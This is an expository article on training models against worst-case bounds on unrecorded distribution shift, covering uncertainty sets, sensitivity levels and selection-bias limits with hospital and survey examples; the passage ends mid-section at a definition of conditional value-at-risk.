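# Training against worst-case bounds on unobserved distribution shift, and choosing how pessimistic to be

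## Training for a deployment population that differs in unrecorded ways

Prediction models are often applied to a different population from the one they were trained on. Hospitals buy risk scores built on other hospitals' patients, and survey researchers fit models to the people who responded and apply them to a whole country. Statisticians have standard corrections for differences in recorded variables, such as age or blood pressure, but the two populations can also differ in ways the data don't record. Worst-case training addresses these unrecorded differences. The analyst assumes a limit on how strong they can be, works out the largest error possible within that limit, and trains the model to minimize that error.

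The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-studied example of a model used at hospitals other than those where it was developed. Epic Systems, a health-record software vendor, released it in 2018 to warn clinicians of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Michigan researchers tested the model on close to 40,000 admissions to their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63.

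Differences between patients explain only part of that gap. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, while the Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that the definition alone can matter a good deal for a locally trained model. For a fairer comparison, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) used the same definition at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The original model's AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's second version, which every site had fine-tuned on its own past patients, did better at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92.

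Health records capture some of the differences between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the original Epic sepsis model did worse where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. Diagnoses are in the health record, so a model can in principle allow for them. Local habits are harder to allow for, because a patient's record doesn't include such things as the hospital's testing policy. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) uses the example of a laboratory test. Doctors order tests for patients they worry about, so the order itself predicts disease. At a hospital that tests everyone on admission, an order is much less informative.

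*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) provides some direct evidence that this happens. Pike trained models to predict death in intensive care at one institution, then tested them on later patients there and on 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals. Information on when and how often staff took measurements improved predictions at the original institution. At the other hospitals it gave no clear benefit, and it made predictions slightly worse when every hospital was weighted equally. Trends in the measurements themselves remained useful in both settings. However, models trained on the many-hospital data benefited from the timing information even when transferred to the single institution, so variety in the training data may protect against some of the problem.

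### What reweighting repairs

Write P for the source distribution, from which the labelled training data come, and Q for the target distribution, which the model meets in deployment. X stands for everything the model can see about a case, Y for the outcome, f for the model, and ℓ for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The quantity that matters in the end is the target error,

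$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

the expected loss on the target distribution. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss on the source data. That is a sensible stand-in for target error when P and Q are the same, and possibly a poor one when they are not.

P and Q can differ in how common each input is, in how outcomes depend on inputs, or in both. Covariate shift is the assumption that only the mix of inputs changes: a patient with given recorded features runs the same risk in either hospital. Under that assumption the analyst can correct the training loss with a density ratio, which measures how much more probable an input is under the target than under the source:

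$$w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(X),Y)]=\mathbb{E}_P[w(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

Here p and q are the densities of the inputs under P and Q. The correction weights each source example by the ratio of its input's density in the target to its density in the source. It needs a sample of target inputs but no target labels. The analyst can estimate the ratios by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and converting its predicted probabilities into these ratios.

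Reweighting also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of input in the target must occur in the source, because absent examples can't be given more weight. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) shows cases with and without overlap, using models that predict employment from US census data. When people aged 25 or under were over-represented in training, reweighting raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data included nobody over 25, collecting data on older people raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

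The same authors also built a case in which the inputs left something out. They trained an employment model in West Virginia without telling it anyone's education and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. If U is the missing variable, the relation a model learns from the source is an average over it:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_u P(y\mid x,u)\,P(u\mid x).$$

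Even if education affects employment in the same way in both states, people with the same recorded variables may have different schooling in Maryland. The average outcome for a given x then changes, and so does the right prediction. This is an unobserved shift, a difference between P and Q that remains after accounting for the recorded variables. A weight that depends only on x can't correct it, because it changes how much each group of people with the same x counts, but not the make-up of the group. When Cai and colleagues added education to the model's inputs, a version trained only on West Virginia reached 70% in Maryland. They knew which variable was missing because they had removed it, but an analyst in the field usually has to guess.

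The main cause of a drop in performance can be either a changed mix of inputs or a changed relation between inputs and outcome. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) examined a hospital readmission model whose accuracy fell from 70% on general patients to 53% on patients with heart failure, and attributed most of the drop to the changed mix of inputs. For a health insurance coverage model moved from Nebraska to Louisiana, the main cause was a changed relation between inputs and outcome, above all for income. The suggested explanation is that the same income buys different things in the two states, which the data did not record even though they included income.

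### The doubly robust estimate

Density ratios are hard to estimate well, and a few huge weights can swamp the average. Statisticians therefore often combine them with a second model, g, which predicts the loss from the inputs. The result is the doubly robust estimate:

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[w(X)\,(\ell(f(X),Y)-g(X))\big]+\mathbb{E}_Q[g(X)].$$

The right-hand term averages the predicted loss over the target's inputs, and the left-hand term uses the labelled source data to correct the prediction's mistakes. If g is right, the mistakes average to zero even if the weights are wrong. If w is right, the two terms in g cancel and the reweighted loss remains. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) develops such an estimator for judging a model in a new population. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) extends the idea to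 source data in which outcomes are known only for some people, such as patients whom a doctor chose to test.

The doubly robust estimate is right if either w or g is right, but only under covariate shift, and as Ulichney and Coston note, the data available before deployment offer no direct test of that assumption. If an important variable is missing, w and g are both built from the same incomplete inputs and can both mislead. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that missing variables are nearly unavoidable with text, because facts about the writer are usually absent and a model's numerical representation of a passage also drops things that any human reader could see. When they estimated how well the language model GPT-4.1 would do on altered versions of competition mathematics problems, the doubly robust estimate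 was too optimistic for both mild and severe alterations.

### A range in place of a number

Suppose a hospital model's only input is whether a patient is younger or older than 65, and its average loss is 0.10 on younger patients and 0.30 on older ones. The source hospital has equal numbers of each, so the average loss there is 0.20. At the target hospital, 80% of patients are older. The density ratios are therefore 0.4 for younger patients and 1.6 for older ones, and the reweighted loss is 0.26.

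Now suppose that older patients are either robust (loss 0.20) or frail (loss 0.60), and that nobody recorded which. A quarter of the older patients at the source are frail. If half of those at the target are frail, the true target error is 0.34. The reweighted estimate stays at 0.26 whatever share of older patients at the target are frail, and so does the doubly robust estimate, because its prediction for older patients also comes from the source.

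Without target labels, the source data and the target's age mix are compatible with any target error from 0.18, if no older patient there is frail, to 0.50, if all of them are. Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that the data limit a quantity to a range but do not determine its value. More source data would not narrow the range, because every additional patient would come from the same source hospital.

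A sensitivity parameter narrows it by assumption. It is a number that limits how strong the unobserved shift may be, and the training data can't reveal its value. In the example it could cap the factor by which the frail share may differ between the hospitals. At a factor of 1 there is no unobserved shift, and the target error is 0.26. At a factor of 2 the frail share lies between 12.5% and 50%, and the error between 0.22 and 0.34. At a factor of 3 the error may be anything from 0.21 to 0.42. The value the analyst picks is the sensitivity level. (Real analysts don't know the loss among patients with an unrecorded trait. Practical methods get round this by working from things the data do show, such as how widely losses vary among patients who look alike.)

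All the target distributions allowed at a given level make up the uncertainty set. The literature also calls it an ambiguity set or a robustness set. Worst-case training then solves

$$\min_f\;\max_{Q'\in\mathcal{U}(\Gamma)}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q'}[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

where Γ is the sensitivity level and 𝒰(Γ) the uncertainty set. The inner maximum is the worst-case risk: the largest expected loss that any permitted target could inflict on the model f. The outer minimum looks for the model whose worst case is mildest.

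### Two lines of descent

The limit on hidden differences comes from causal inference. Researchers who compare treated and untreated patients outside a randomised trial worry that some unmeasured trait influenced who got the treatment. Paul Rosenbaum bounded how far the odds of treatment may differ between two people with the same recorded traits, then checked whether the study's conclusion still held. Zhiqiang Tan's related 2006 model compares the odds of treatment given all traits with the odds given only the recorded ones. *Learning from a Biased Sample* (Sahoo, Lei and Wager, 2022) applies a limit with much the same structure to who gets into the training data rather than who gets treated.

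The min-max formulation comes from operations research, where it is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In 2013 Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues were among those who introduced sets containing every distribution within an adjustable distance, or radius, of a reference, typically the observed data.

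In much of that work the radius covers sampling error, the mismatch between a finite sample and its population. Such a radius should shrink as data accumulate, and Kuhn and colleagues show that when it falls to zero and the reference distribution converges on the true one, the problem becomes ordinary optimisation. A sensitivity level has no reason to shrink, because more data doesn't remove the shift it covers. Sahoo and colleagues stress that the sampling bias they guard against would remain even with infinitely many samples. Anyone who sets a sensitivity level using a rule designed for sampling error will therefore assume almost no hidden shift when the dataset is large enough.

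### Worst-case risk is not target error

Finite-sample bounds, worst-case risk and target error are easily confused. A finite-sample bound limits how far an estimate, including an estimate of worst-case risk, may be from the value that unlimited data would give. Worst-case risk depends on the model and the uncertainty set the analyst chose, while target error depends on the model and the one distribution it meets in deployment. If the uncertainty set contains that distribution, the worst-case risk is at least as large as the target error. Otherwise, the worst-case risk guarantees nothing about deployment.

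Even when the guarantee holds, the model with the lowest worst-case risk may not have the lowest target error. Suppose the invented hospital also has a more cautious model, with a loss of 0.10 on younger patients, 0.30 on robust older patients and 0.40 on frail ones. This model is less accurate on robust older patients but more accurate on frail ones.

| Frail share of older patients at the target | Target error, ordinary model | Target error, cautious model |
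|---|---|---|
| 25% (as at the source) | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 33% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0.42 | 0.32 |

ERM picks the ordinary model, with or without reweighting. Worst-case training at a factor of 2 compares the two models at a frail share of 50%, the worst that level permits, and picks the cautious one. The cautious model is more accurate if more than a third of older patients at the target are frail, and less accurate if fewer are. The uncertainty set contains both kinds of hospital, but the objective depends only on the worst of them. On two real text datasets, Lin and colleagues found that performance on the target first improved and then declined as they raised the level of pessimism, so the choice of level can determine whether the method helps at all.

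## Deciding which shifts the bound must cover

In the hospital example, the sensitivity level was the factor by which the share of frail patients could differ between hospitals. This definition was possible only because the example named the unobserved trait. An analyst who can't name the trait has to limit the shift some other way. Each kind of limit has its own unit and allows a different set of target distributions. With the wrong kind, the real target may lie outside the uncertainty set no matter how high the level is set.

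### Balls around the source distribution

The most general option is to include every distribution within a fixed distance of the source. Kuhn and colleagues explain that such neighbourhoods became popular because early work constrained only summary statistics such as the mean and variance. Very different distributions can share these statistics, so the earlier sets included many distributions that ample historical data would rule out.

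One family of distances, the f-divergences, works through density ratios. Let L be the ratio of target to source density for inputs and labels together, and let f be a convex function with f(1) = 0. The ball of radius ρ contains every target distribution for which

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f(L)]\le\rho .$$

A common choice is f(t) = (t − 1)²/2, the χ² divergence, which makes the radius a limit on half the variance of the density ratio. For small radii the worst-case risk is then

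$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)},$$

the average source loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation. In the hospital example, the change in age mix gives density ratios of 0.4 and 1.6, so a radius of 0.18 is just enough to cover it. The reweighted loss after that change was 0.26. If everyone in a group has the same loss, the worst-case risk at this radius is about 0.30, because the worst distribution in the ball adds frail patients instead of older patients in general. The ball does not distinguish recorded differences from hidden ones.

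Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a form that holds at every radius:

$$\min_{\eta}\Big\{\sqrt{1+2\rho}\,\big(\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+^2]\big)^{1/2}+\eta\Big\}.$$

The subscript + replaces negative values with zero, so only losses above the threshold η count. Training concentrates on the hardest examples.

An f-divergence ball contains every reweighting of the source data whose divergence from the source is at most the radius ρ. It excludes anything absent from the source, so if no source patient is over 90, no distribution in the ball contains one. The function f determines how much extreme weights add to the divergence, and a steeper f gives a smaller ball at the same radius. Duchi and Namkoong regard how to choose f and ρ as an open question. The ball suits an analyst who expects the same kinds of cases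 in different proportions and can't say much more about the shift.

In simulations, they trained linear classifiers on 100 examples and then rotated the true boundary between the classes. Ordinary training had the lowest average loss without rotation, and the most pessimistic training had the lowest under large rotations. In some problems, though, training against the worst case in the ball produces the same model as ordinary training. With unlimited data, this happens at every radius for a linear regression that has the right form and symmetric, single-peaked noise. Something similar can happen in classification.

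A Wasserstein ball instead limits how far someone would have to move the source data to turn it into the target data. If c is the distance between two data points, the Wasserstein distance is

$$W(P,Q)=\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(Z,Z')\sim\pi}[c(Z,Z')],$$

where π ranges over all ways of pairing source points Z with target points Z′. The radius has the units of c, which might be millimetres of mercury for blood pressure or brightness for pixels. Values that never occurred at the source are allowed, provided that they lie near values that did. Large movements of many points are not.

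A Wasserstein ball fits changes in measurement, such as a recalibrated laboratory machine or a noisier camera. It fits a change in patient mix badly, because a hospital with twice as many frail patients has different patients, rather than slightly different measurements of the same ones. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, note that Wasserstein balls protect against shifts such as adversarial attacks but don't guarantee performance on subpopulations. They are also harder to compute with. An analyst who wants to rule out changes in labels can set an infinite cost for moving a point to one with a different label.

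For cases where the analyst knows the direction of a shift but not its size, *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) proposes setting the radius of the uncertainty ball to the distance between the source and a target shifted by a chosen amount. The analyst can then set the radius by judging, for example, how far average age might drift. The ball still includes equally distant shifts in every other direction.

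*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests limits of this type on photographs degraded by noise, blur or fog at five levels of severity. The methods tested produce prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to contain the right one with a stated probability. The most robust method allowed for slight changes to every image and arbitrary changes to a small fraction of them. Its full guarantee held for all three kinds of damage only at the two mildest levels.

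### A minimum subpopulation size

Few clinicians could say whether a χ² radius of 0.18 is reasonable, but they may have a view on how small a group of patients the model should still serve well. Duchi and colleagues use group size as the parameter. They assume that the target's inputs come from some hidden subpopulation that makes up at least a share α₀ of the source:

$$P_X=\alpha Q_X+(1-\alpha)R_X,\qquad \alpha\ge\alpha_0,$$

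where R stands for everyone else. This is the same as capping the density ratio of the inputs at 1/α₀, so a smaller α₀ means a more pessimistic objective. At α₀ = 0.1, the uncertainty set includes every group that makes up a tenth or more of the source, whether or not anyone has thought to define it. It excludes smaller groups and new kinds of input.

The worst-case risk is then the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst α₀ share of inputs, ranked by expected loss. The ranking uses expected loss because a single large loss may be bad luck. Duchi and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a line through the origin. In their data, the 85% of points to the right of zero are noisy, while the 15% to the left follow the opposite slope without noise. Ordinary training fits the right-hand group and fails on the left. Ranking by actual loss doesn't help much, since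 many of the largest losses come from noise on the right. Ranking by expected loss picks out the left-hand group.

However, the analyst must estimate that expected loss. This is fairly easy when several people have labelled each example. Otherwise, Duchi and colleagues assume that similar inputs have similar expected losses. In one simulation, they set α₀ to 0.3 when the true minority was 15% of the data. The model's worst-case loss was at most 1.2 times that of a model built with knowledge of the groups, so a moderate error in α₀ did little harm there.

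So far this covers only changes in inputs. To allow for hidden confounding, Duchi and colleagues let the subpopulation depend on an unrecorded variable C as well, and add a second limit:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid X]-\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid X,C]\,\big|\le\delta .$$

δ is the most that knowing C could change the expected loss for a given input. At δ = 0 only the inputs can shift, and as δ grows the method approaches one that limits the shift in inputs and labels jointly.

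In the hospital example, older patients have an average loss of 0.30 and frail ones 0.60, so δ must be at least 0.30. Frail patients make up 12.5% of the source. If half of the target's older patients are frail, frail patients make up 40% of the target, which is 3.2 times their share of the source, so α₀ can be at most about 0.31. In simulations with a hidden variable, raising δ along with the actual confounding gave roughly the lowest worst-case losses, and ordinary training and the joint method did worse. A plausible limit for δ is hard to judge before training because δ is in units of loss, and the loss depends on the model.

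Setting a minimum subpopulation size makes sense when the concern is a neglected group within the source population, but less so when the target is another institution with its own habits. Thams and colleagues consider a hospital that orders a laboratory test for 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. If the analyst takes the worst 20% of patients within each of those two categories, the worst case is a population in which every healthy patient was tested and no sick patient was. Even a moderate-sounding size of 20% therefore allows a testing policy that no real hospital has.

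### Shifts named in advance

Thams and colleagues avoid such cases by having the analyst write down which mechanism may change. If O = 1 means that a doctor orders the test and Y = 1 means that the patient is sick, the shifted policy in their example is

$$P_\delta(O=1\mid Y)=\sigma(-1+2Y+\delta_0+\delta_1Y),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into probabilities. The parameters δ₀ and δ₁ are changes in log-odds, and the source hospital has both at zero. Setting δ₀ to 2 raises testing from 27% to 73% among healthy patients and from 73% to 95% among sick ones. The second parameter allows an extra change for the sick. The analyst limits the size of these parameters and looks for the worst combination.

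Everything outside the named mechanism stays fixed, but the analyst can see which changes are harmful. The example model improved slightly when testing became a little more common and got worse when it became much more common. Reducing testing did more harm than increasing it by the same amount.

The variables that shift must be recorded in the source data, but they need not be inputs to the model. Thams and colleagues showed this with a classifier that predicted gender from images of synthetic faces. The classifier used only the images, but the researchers also had attributes such as baldness and lipstick. They allowed 31 parameters to vary with a limit of 2 on their combined size, and the shifts they found reduced accuracy from 91% to 87% on average. At a limit of 8, the average drop was 23 percentage points. Because each harmful shift is expressed as changes in familiar attributes, an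 expert can judge whether it is plausible. In one case, the share of older women who were bald rose from about 5% to 11%.

Thams and colleagues' method evaluates a finished model and doesn't train one. It approximates the loss as a quadratic function of the parameters that describe the shift, which works best for small shifts. The method is a good choice when staff can say which policies or relationships are likely to change. Thams and colleagues warn that if the named shifts omit an important one, the estimated worst-case loss may be too optimistic.

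### Shifts seen across training environments

An analyst with data from several hospitals can use the differences between them as a guide to future differences. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study this approach for linear models. In each environment e,

$$X_e=A_e+\eta,\qquad Y_e=\beta^{*\top}X_e+\xi .$$

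Here A is the environment's own shift in the inputs, β* is the true effect of the inputs on the outcome, and η and ξ are noise. Unrecorded causes may affect both noise terms, which makes them correlated. An ordinary regression absorbs that correlation, and its predictions suffer when A changes. The uncertainty set limits the size of A in the target:

$$\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\preceq\gamma M_{\text{seen}}+\gamma' RR^\top .$$

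The matrix M_seen covers directions in which the training environments differed, and R covers new directions. If M_seen is the average squared shift in training, γ = 4 allows shifts about twice as large as those seen. The other parameter, γ′, is measured in squared input units.

Along the seen directions, the training data show how the outcome responds when the inputs shift. Along the new ones, different values of β* fit the training data equally well and imply different worst-case risks. The worst-case risk is therefore itself only partly identified, even after the analyst has fixed γ and γ′. Kostin and colleagues take the largest value compatible with the data. To keep it finite they need one more assumption, a limit on the length of β*. For a model with coefficients β, the result is

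$$\gamma'\big(C+\lVert R^\top\beta\rVert\big)^2+\gamma(\beta_S-\beta)^\top M_{\text{seen}}(\beta_S-\beta)+\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[(Y-\beta^\top X)^2\big].$$

The right-hand term is the ordinary squared error in an unshifted reference environment. The middle term penalises departures from β_S, the part of the true effect that the data identify. The left-hand term penalises any reliance on the new directions, where C is the greatest possible length of the part of the true effect that the data do not identify. When γ′ is large enough, the best model ignores those directions. Its worst-case risk still rises in proportion to γ′, so no choice of model can fully make up for having seen too few kinds of shift.

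Kostin and colleagues tested the idea on 28 problems, each of which was to predict one gene's activity from that of three others. The training data combined undisturbed cells with cells that had one of the three predictor genes disabled. When the test cells had the same gene disabled, the best methods included anchor regression, which guards against larger versions of the shifts seen in training. As the share of test cells with a different gene disabled grew, such methods fell further behind the one that allowed for shifts in new directions.

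This model has an important restriction for hidden shift. The unrecorded causes can distort the relation between inputs and outcome, but their own distribution must stay the same. A hospital with more frail patients is therefore outside the uncertainty set at any level. Bellot and van der Schaar (2022), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, can include it by combining the training distributions:

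$$Q=\sum_e a_eP_e,\qquad \sum_e a_e=1,\qquad a_e\ge-\kappa .$$

At κ = 0, the target must be a mixture of the training environments. A positive κ allows negative weights, so the target can fall outside the range seen in training. For example, if 25% of older patients are frail at one hospital and 35% at another, otherwise identical hospital, mixtures cover shares from 25% to 35%, while κ = 1 extends the range to 15% to 45%. If the share were 25% at both hospitals, no value of κ would add any variation. Environment-based limits are therefore useful when the training sites already differ in the ways that future sites will.

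### Limiting inputs and labels together, or only labels given inputs

Two other options have their own sections. Sahoo and colleagues limit selection bias by capping the factor Γ by which a person's outcome may raise or lower their chance of entering the training data, relative to others with the same recorded features. Lin and colleagues limit the effect of omitted variables by capping how much those variables would add to predictions of the loss and to the density ratio, and how strongly those two additions are correlated.

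Both are aimed at what remains after the analyst has dealt with recorded differences. The selection-bias limit is equivalent to a limit on the labels given the inputs,

$$\Gamma^{-1}\le\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}\le\Gamma ,$$

and leaves the mix of inputs almost free. This is a conditional limit. A joint limit applies the same bounds to q(x, y)/p(x, y), so changes in inputs and changes in labels share one allowance. The f-divergence ball above is also joint.

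Sahoo and colleagues argue for the conditional version, partly because it usually needs a lower Γ. In the hospital example, the density ratio for younger patients is 0.4, so a joint limit needs a Γ of at least 2.5 even if there is no hidden shift, whereas a conditional limit can stay at 1. Reweighting can correct for a known age mix, so there is little reason to be pessimistic about it.

A joint limit can also direct the pessimism to the wrong place, as Sahoo and colleagues show in a two-group example. The smaller group makes up a quarter of the data and has outcomes of either +4 or −4, while outcomes in the larger group are either +10 or −10. Two thirds of outcomes are positive in each group. The model takes the group as input and is trained with squared error, so ordinary training predicts each group's average, which is 1.33 for the smaller group and 3.33 for the larger.

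Under the conditional limit, the worst target has as many negative outcomes as Γ allows, which raises their share from 1/3 to Γ/3. The average outcome in a group with values ±y becomes

$$y\left(1-\frac{2\Gamma}{3}\right),$$

and this is the best prediction until it reaches zero at Γ = 1.5. Beyond that level the prediction stays at zero, where positive and negative outcomes cause equal errors and changing their shares does no further damage.

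Under the joint limit, the worst target can also change the sizes of the groups. The largest errors are in the ±10 group, so it gives both outcomes in the ±4 group the smallest permitted weight, 1/Γ. Their proportions don't change, and neither does the prediction of 1.33. All the caution falls on the ±10 group, for which the prediction is

$$10-\frac{20\Gamma^2}{4\Gamma-1}$$

until that reaches zero, at a level of about 1.71.

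| Level Γ | Conditional limit: ±4 group | Conditional limit: ±10 group | Joint limit: ±4 group | Joint limit: ±10 group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| 1.2 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 2.42 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1.75 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |

Above a level of about 1.43, the joint limit reverses the order of the predictions, so the ±10 group gets the lower one even though its source average is higher and the two groups differ only in scale. The model gained nothing from preparing for a change in the groups' sizes, because it could already predict separately for each group. The joint limit also gave the ±4 group no protection against a hidden change in its share of positive outcomes.

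The conditional approach requires more information about the target when the model is simple. A flexible model can find the best cautious prediction for each input separately, so the target's mix of inputs doesn't matter. A linear model has to trade accuracy on some inputs against accuracy on others, and Sahoo and colleagues show that it then needs density ratios for the target. If the analyst has no information about the target's inputs, a joint limit may be more practical, but it must be wide enough to cover the change in inputs too.

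Separate limits can still interact. *Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes shifts in inputs from disagreement over labels and shows that the inputs determine how much the disagreement matters. If doctors disagree mainly about very old patients, a modest increase in the number of those patients can greatly increase the total uncertainty. A conditional limit is therefore worth checking against the inputs expected at the target.

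The analyst can also choose whether to limit the missing trait or its effect on outcomes. For medical trials whose results doctors want to apply to a new population, *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) limits how far the distribution of outcomes may change within each treatment group, whereas earlier work limited changes in an unmeasured trait. This suits an analyst who has a sense of how much outcomes vary between populations but no particular trait in mind.

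The options require different kinds of knowledge:

| Option | What the parameter measures | What the analyst needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| f-divergence ball | Average cost of reweighting the source | That the target contains the same kinds of case, and roughly how different their proportions could be |
| Wasserstein ball | Distance that data points may move | A meaningful distance between cases, and the likely size of measurement changes |
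| Minimum subpopulation size | Smallest share of the source that the target could resemble | The smallest group that matters, and that labels given inputs are stable |
| Minimum size with hidden confounding | The same share, plus the largest effect of a hidden variable on expected loss | Both of those quantities |
| Shifts named in advance | Change in a named mechanism, often in log-odds | Which mechanisms may change, with source records of the variables involved |
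| Shifts in seen and new directions | Size of the input shift in each set of directions | Data from several environments, a limit on the true effects, and that hidden causes keep the same distribution |
| Combinations of training environments | How far to extend the differences between environments | Data from environments that already differ in the relevant way |
| Selection-bias limit | Factor by which outcomes may alter selection, given the inputs | How selective the sampling could be, plus the target's inputs if the model is simple |
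| Omitted-variable limits | Explanatory strength of the missing variables | Unlabelled target inputs, and recorded variables to compare the missing ones with |

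## Training against a limited selection bias

The selection-bias limit suits an analyst who thinks people's outcomes affected who entered the training data but can't say through which trait. For example, people with severe anxiety might be less or more likely to answer an online survey than others of the same age and income. Sahoo and colleagues turned the limit into a training method called Rockafellar-Uryasev (RU) regression, which replaces the ordinary loss with a longer formula and trains a second network alongside the model. It needs no target labels, and with a flexible model it needs no target data at all.

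### From selection to labels

Imagine that cases come from the target distribution Q, and that each one either enters the training data (S = 1) or doesn't. The source distribution P describes the cases that entered. Sahoo and colleagues' assumption, which they call conditional Γ-biased sampling, is

$$\Gamma^{-1}\le\frac{\Pr(S=1\mid x,y)}{\Pr(S=1\mid x)}\le\Gamma .$$

The denominator is the average chance of selection among people with recorded features x, and the numerator is the chance among those who also have outcome y. Recorded features can affect selection to almost any degree, because Γ limits only how much the chance of selection varies with the outcome among people with the same features. The outcome needn't affect selection directly, because a hidden trait that influences both produces the same pattern.

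By Bayes' rule, the labels in the source are

$$p(y\mid x)=q(y\mid x)\,\frac{\Pr(S=1\mid x,y)}{\Pr(S=1\mid x)} .$$

Dividing gives the ratio of target to source label density:

$$\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}=\frac{\Pr(S=1\mid x)}{\Pr(S=1\mid x,y)} .$$

This is the reciprocal of the selection ratio, so it also lies between 1/Γ and Γ. Conversely, if a target's label ratios stay within these limits and no kind of input is vastly rarer in the target than in the source, some selection process of the assumed kind could have produced the source data from the target.

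Suppose that 20% of people with a certain age and income are depressed, and that 3% of them answer a survey, compared with 6% of the others. The average response rate is then 5.4%, and depressed people make up only 11.1% of respondents. The label ratio is 5.4/3 = 1.8 for depressed people and 5.4/6 = 0.9 for the rest, so the smallest Γ that allows for this bias is 1.8. It is less than 2, the ratio between the two groups' response rates, because Γ bounds each group's response rate relative to the average.

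This Γ is not interchangeable with the one in Tan's model of treatment decisions, because it limits probabilities rather than odds. The two limits are nearly equal when selection is rare, as in a survey that few people answer, but can differ more when it is common. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (Edmonds, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses Tan's model to train risk scores.

### The worst target for a given model

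A finished model makes the same prediction for everyone with the same recorded features, but their outcomes differ and so do their losses. Within such a group, a target distribution in the uncertainty set multiplies the source probability of each outcome by a weight w(y) between 1/Γ and Γ. The weights must average to one under the source distribution because the target probabilities must sum to one.

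The worst target gives weight Γ to every loss above some threshold and weight 1/Γ to every loss below it. Otherwise, some outcome would have a weight below Γ while another with a smaller loss had a weight above 1/Γ. Moving a little probability from the smaller loss to the larger one would then raise the expected loss without breaking any limit.

The requirement that the weights average one fixes the threshold. If a share t of the outcomes lies above it, then

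$$\Gamma t+\Gamma^{-1}(1-t)=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\frac{1-\Gamma^{-1}}{\Gamma-\Gamma^{-1}}=\frac{1}{\Gamma+1}.$$

The threshold is thus the quantile η = Γ/(Γ+1) of the losses. In the worst target, outcomes with losses above it have a total probability of Γ × 1/(Γ+1), which is also Γ/(Γ+1).

| Level Γ | Share of source outcomes above the threshold | Their share in the worst target |
|---|---|---|
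| 1.5 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 20% | 80% |
| 8 | 11% | 89% |
| 16 | 6% | 94% |

Even a level of 2 means preparing for a target in which the worst third of source outcomes makes up two thirds of all outcomes. At a level of 16, the worst 6% makes up nearly all of them.

The weights have to average one for each kind of input. If they only had to average one overall, the result would be the joint limit, which allows unwanted changes in the mix of recorded features. Edmonds and colleagues faced a similar problem with scores used to decide who should get scarce help such as housing. Their training records come from caseworkers who based decisions partly on information they never wrote down. An odds limit alone allows reweightings that contradict the known mix of recorded features, so Edmonds and colleagues added a constraint to keep the mix close to the real one. They also assumed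 that the caseworkers' unrecorded information had, on average, helped identify the people most at risk.

They tested the method on 15 public datasets with artificial confounding added. The two extra conditions reduced calibration error, the typical gap between predicted and actual risk, by up to 9.8% compared with the odds limit alone, and by up to 28.9% compared with a doubly robust method that ignored hidden confounding. However, when there was no confounding, the robust scores had a calibration error of 0.074 even at the lowest odds limit above 1 that they tried, compared with 0.061 for ordinary reweighting.

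### Building the threshold into the loss

The worst-case weights are awkward to use directly in training. They depend on the threshold, which differs from input to input and moves whenever the model changes. Sahoo and colleagues get round this with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which the minimum-subpopulation method applied to groups of inputs. Here it applies to the outcomes of people with the same inputs. For a loss L with a continuous distribution and q_η as its η quantile,

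$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\eta(L)=\mathbb{E}[L\mid L\ge q_\eta].$$

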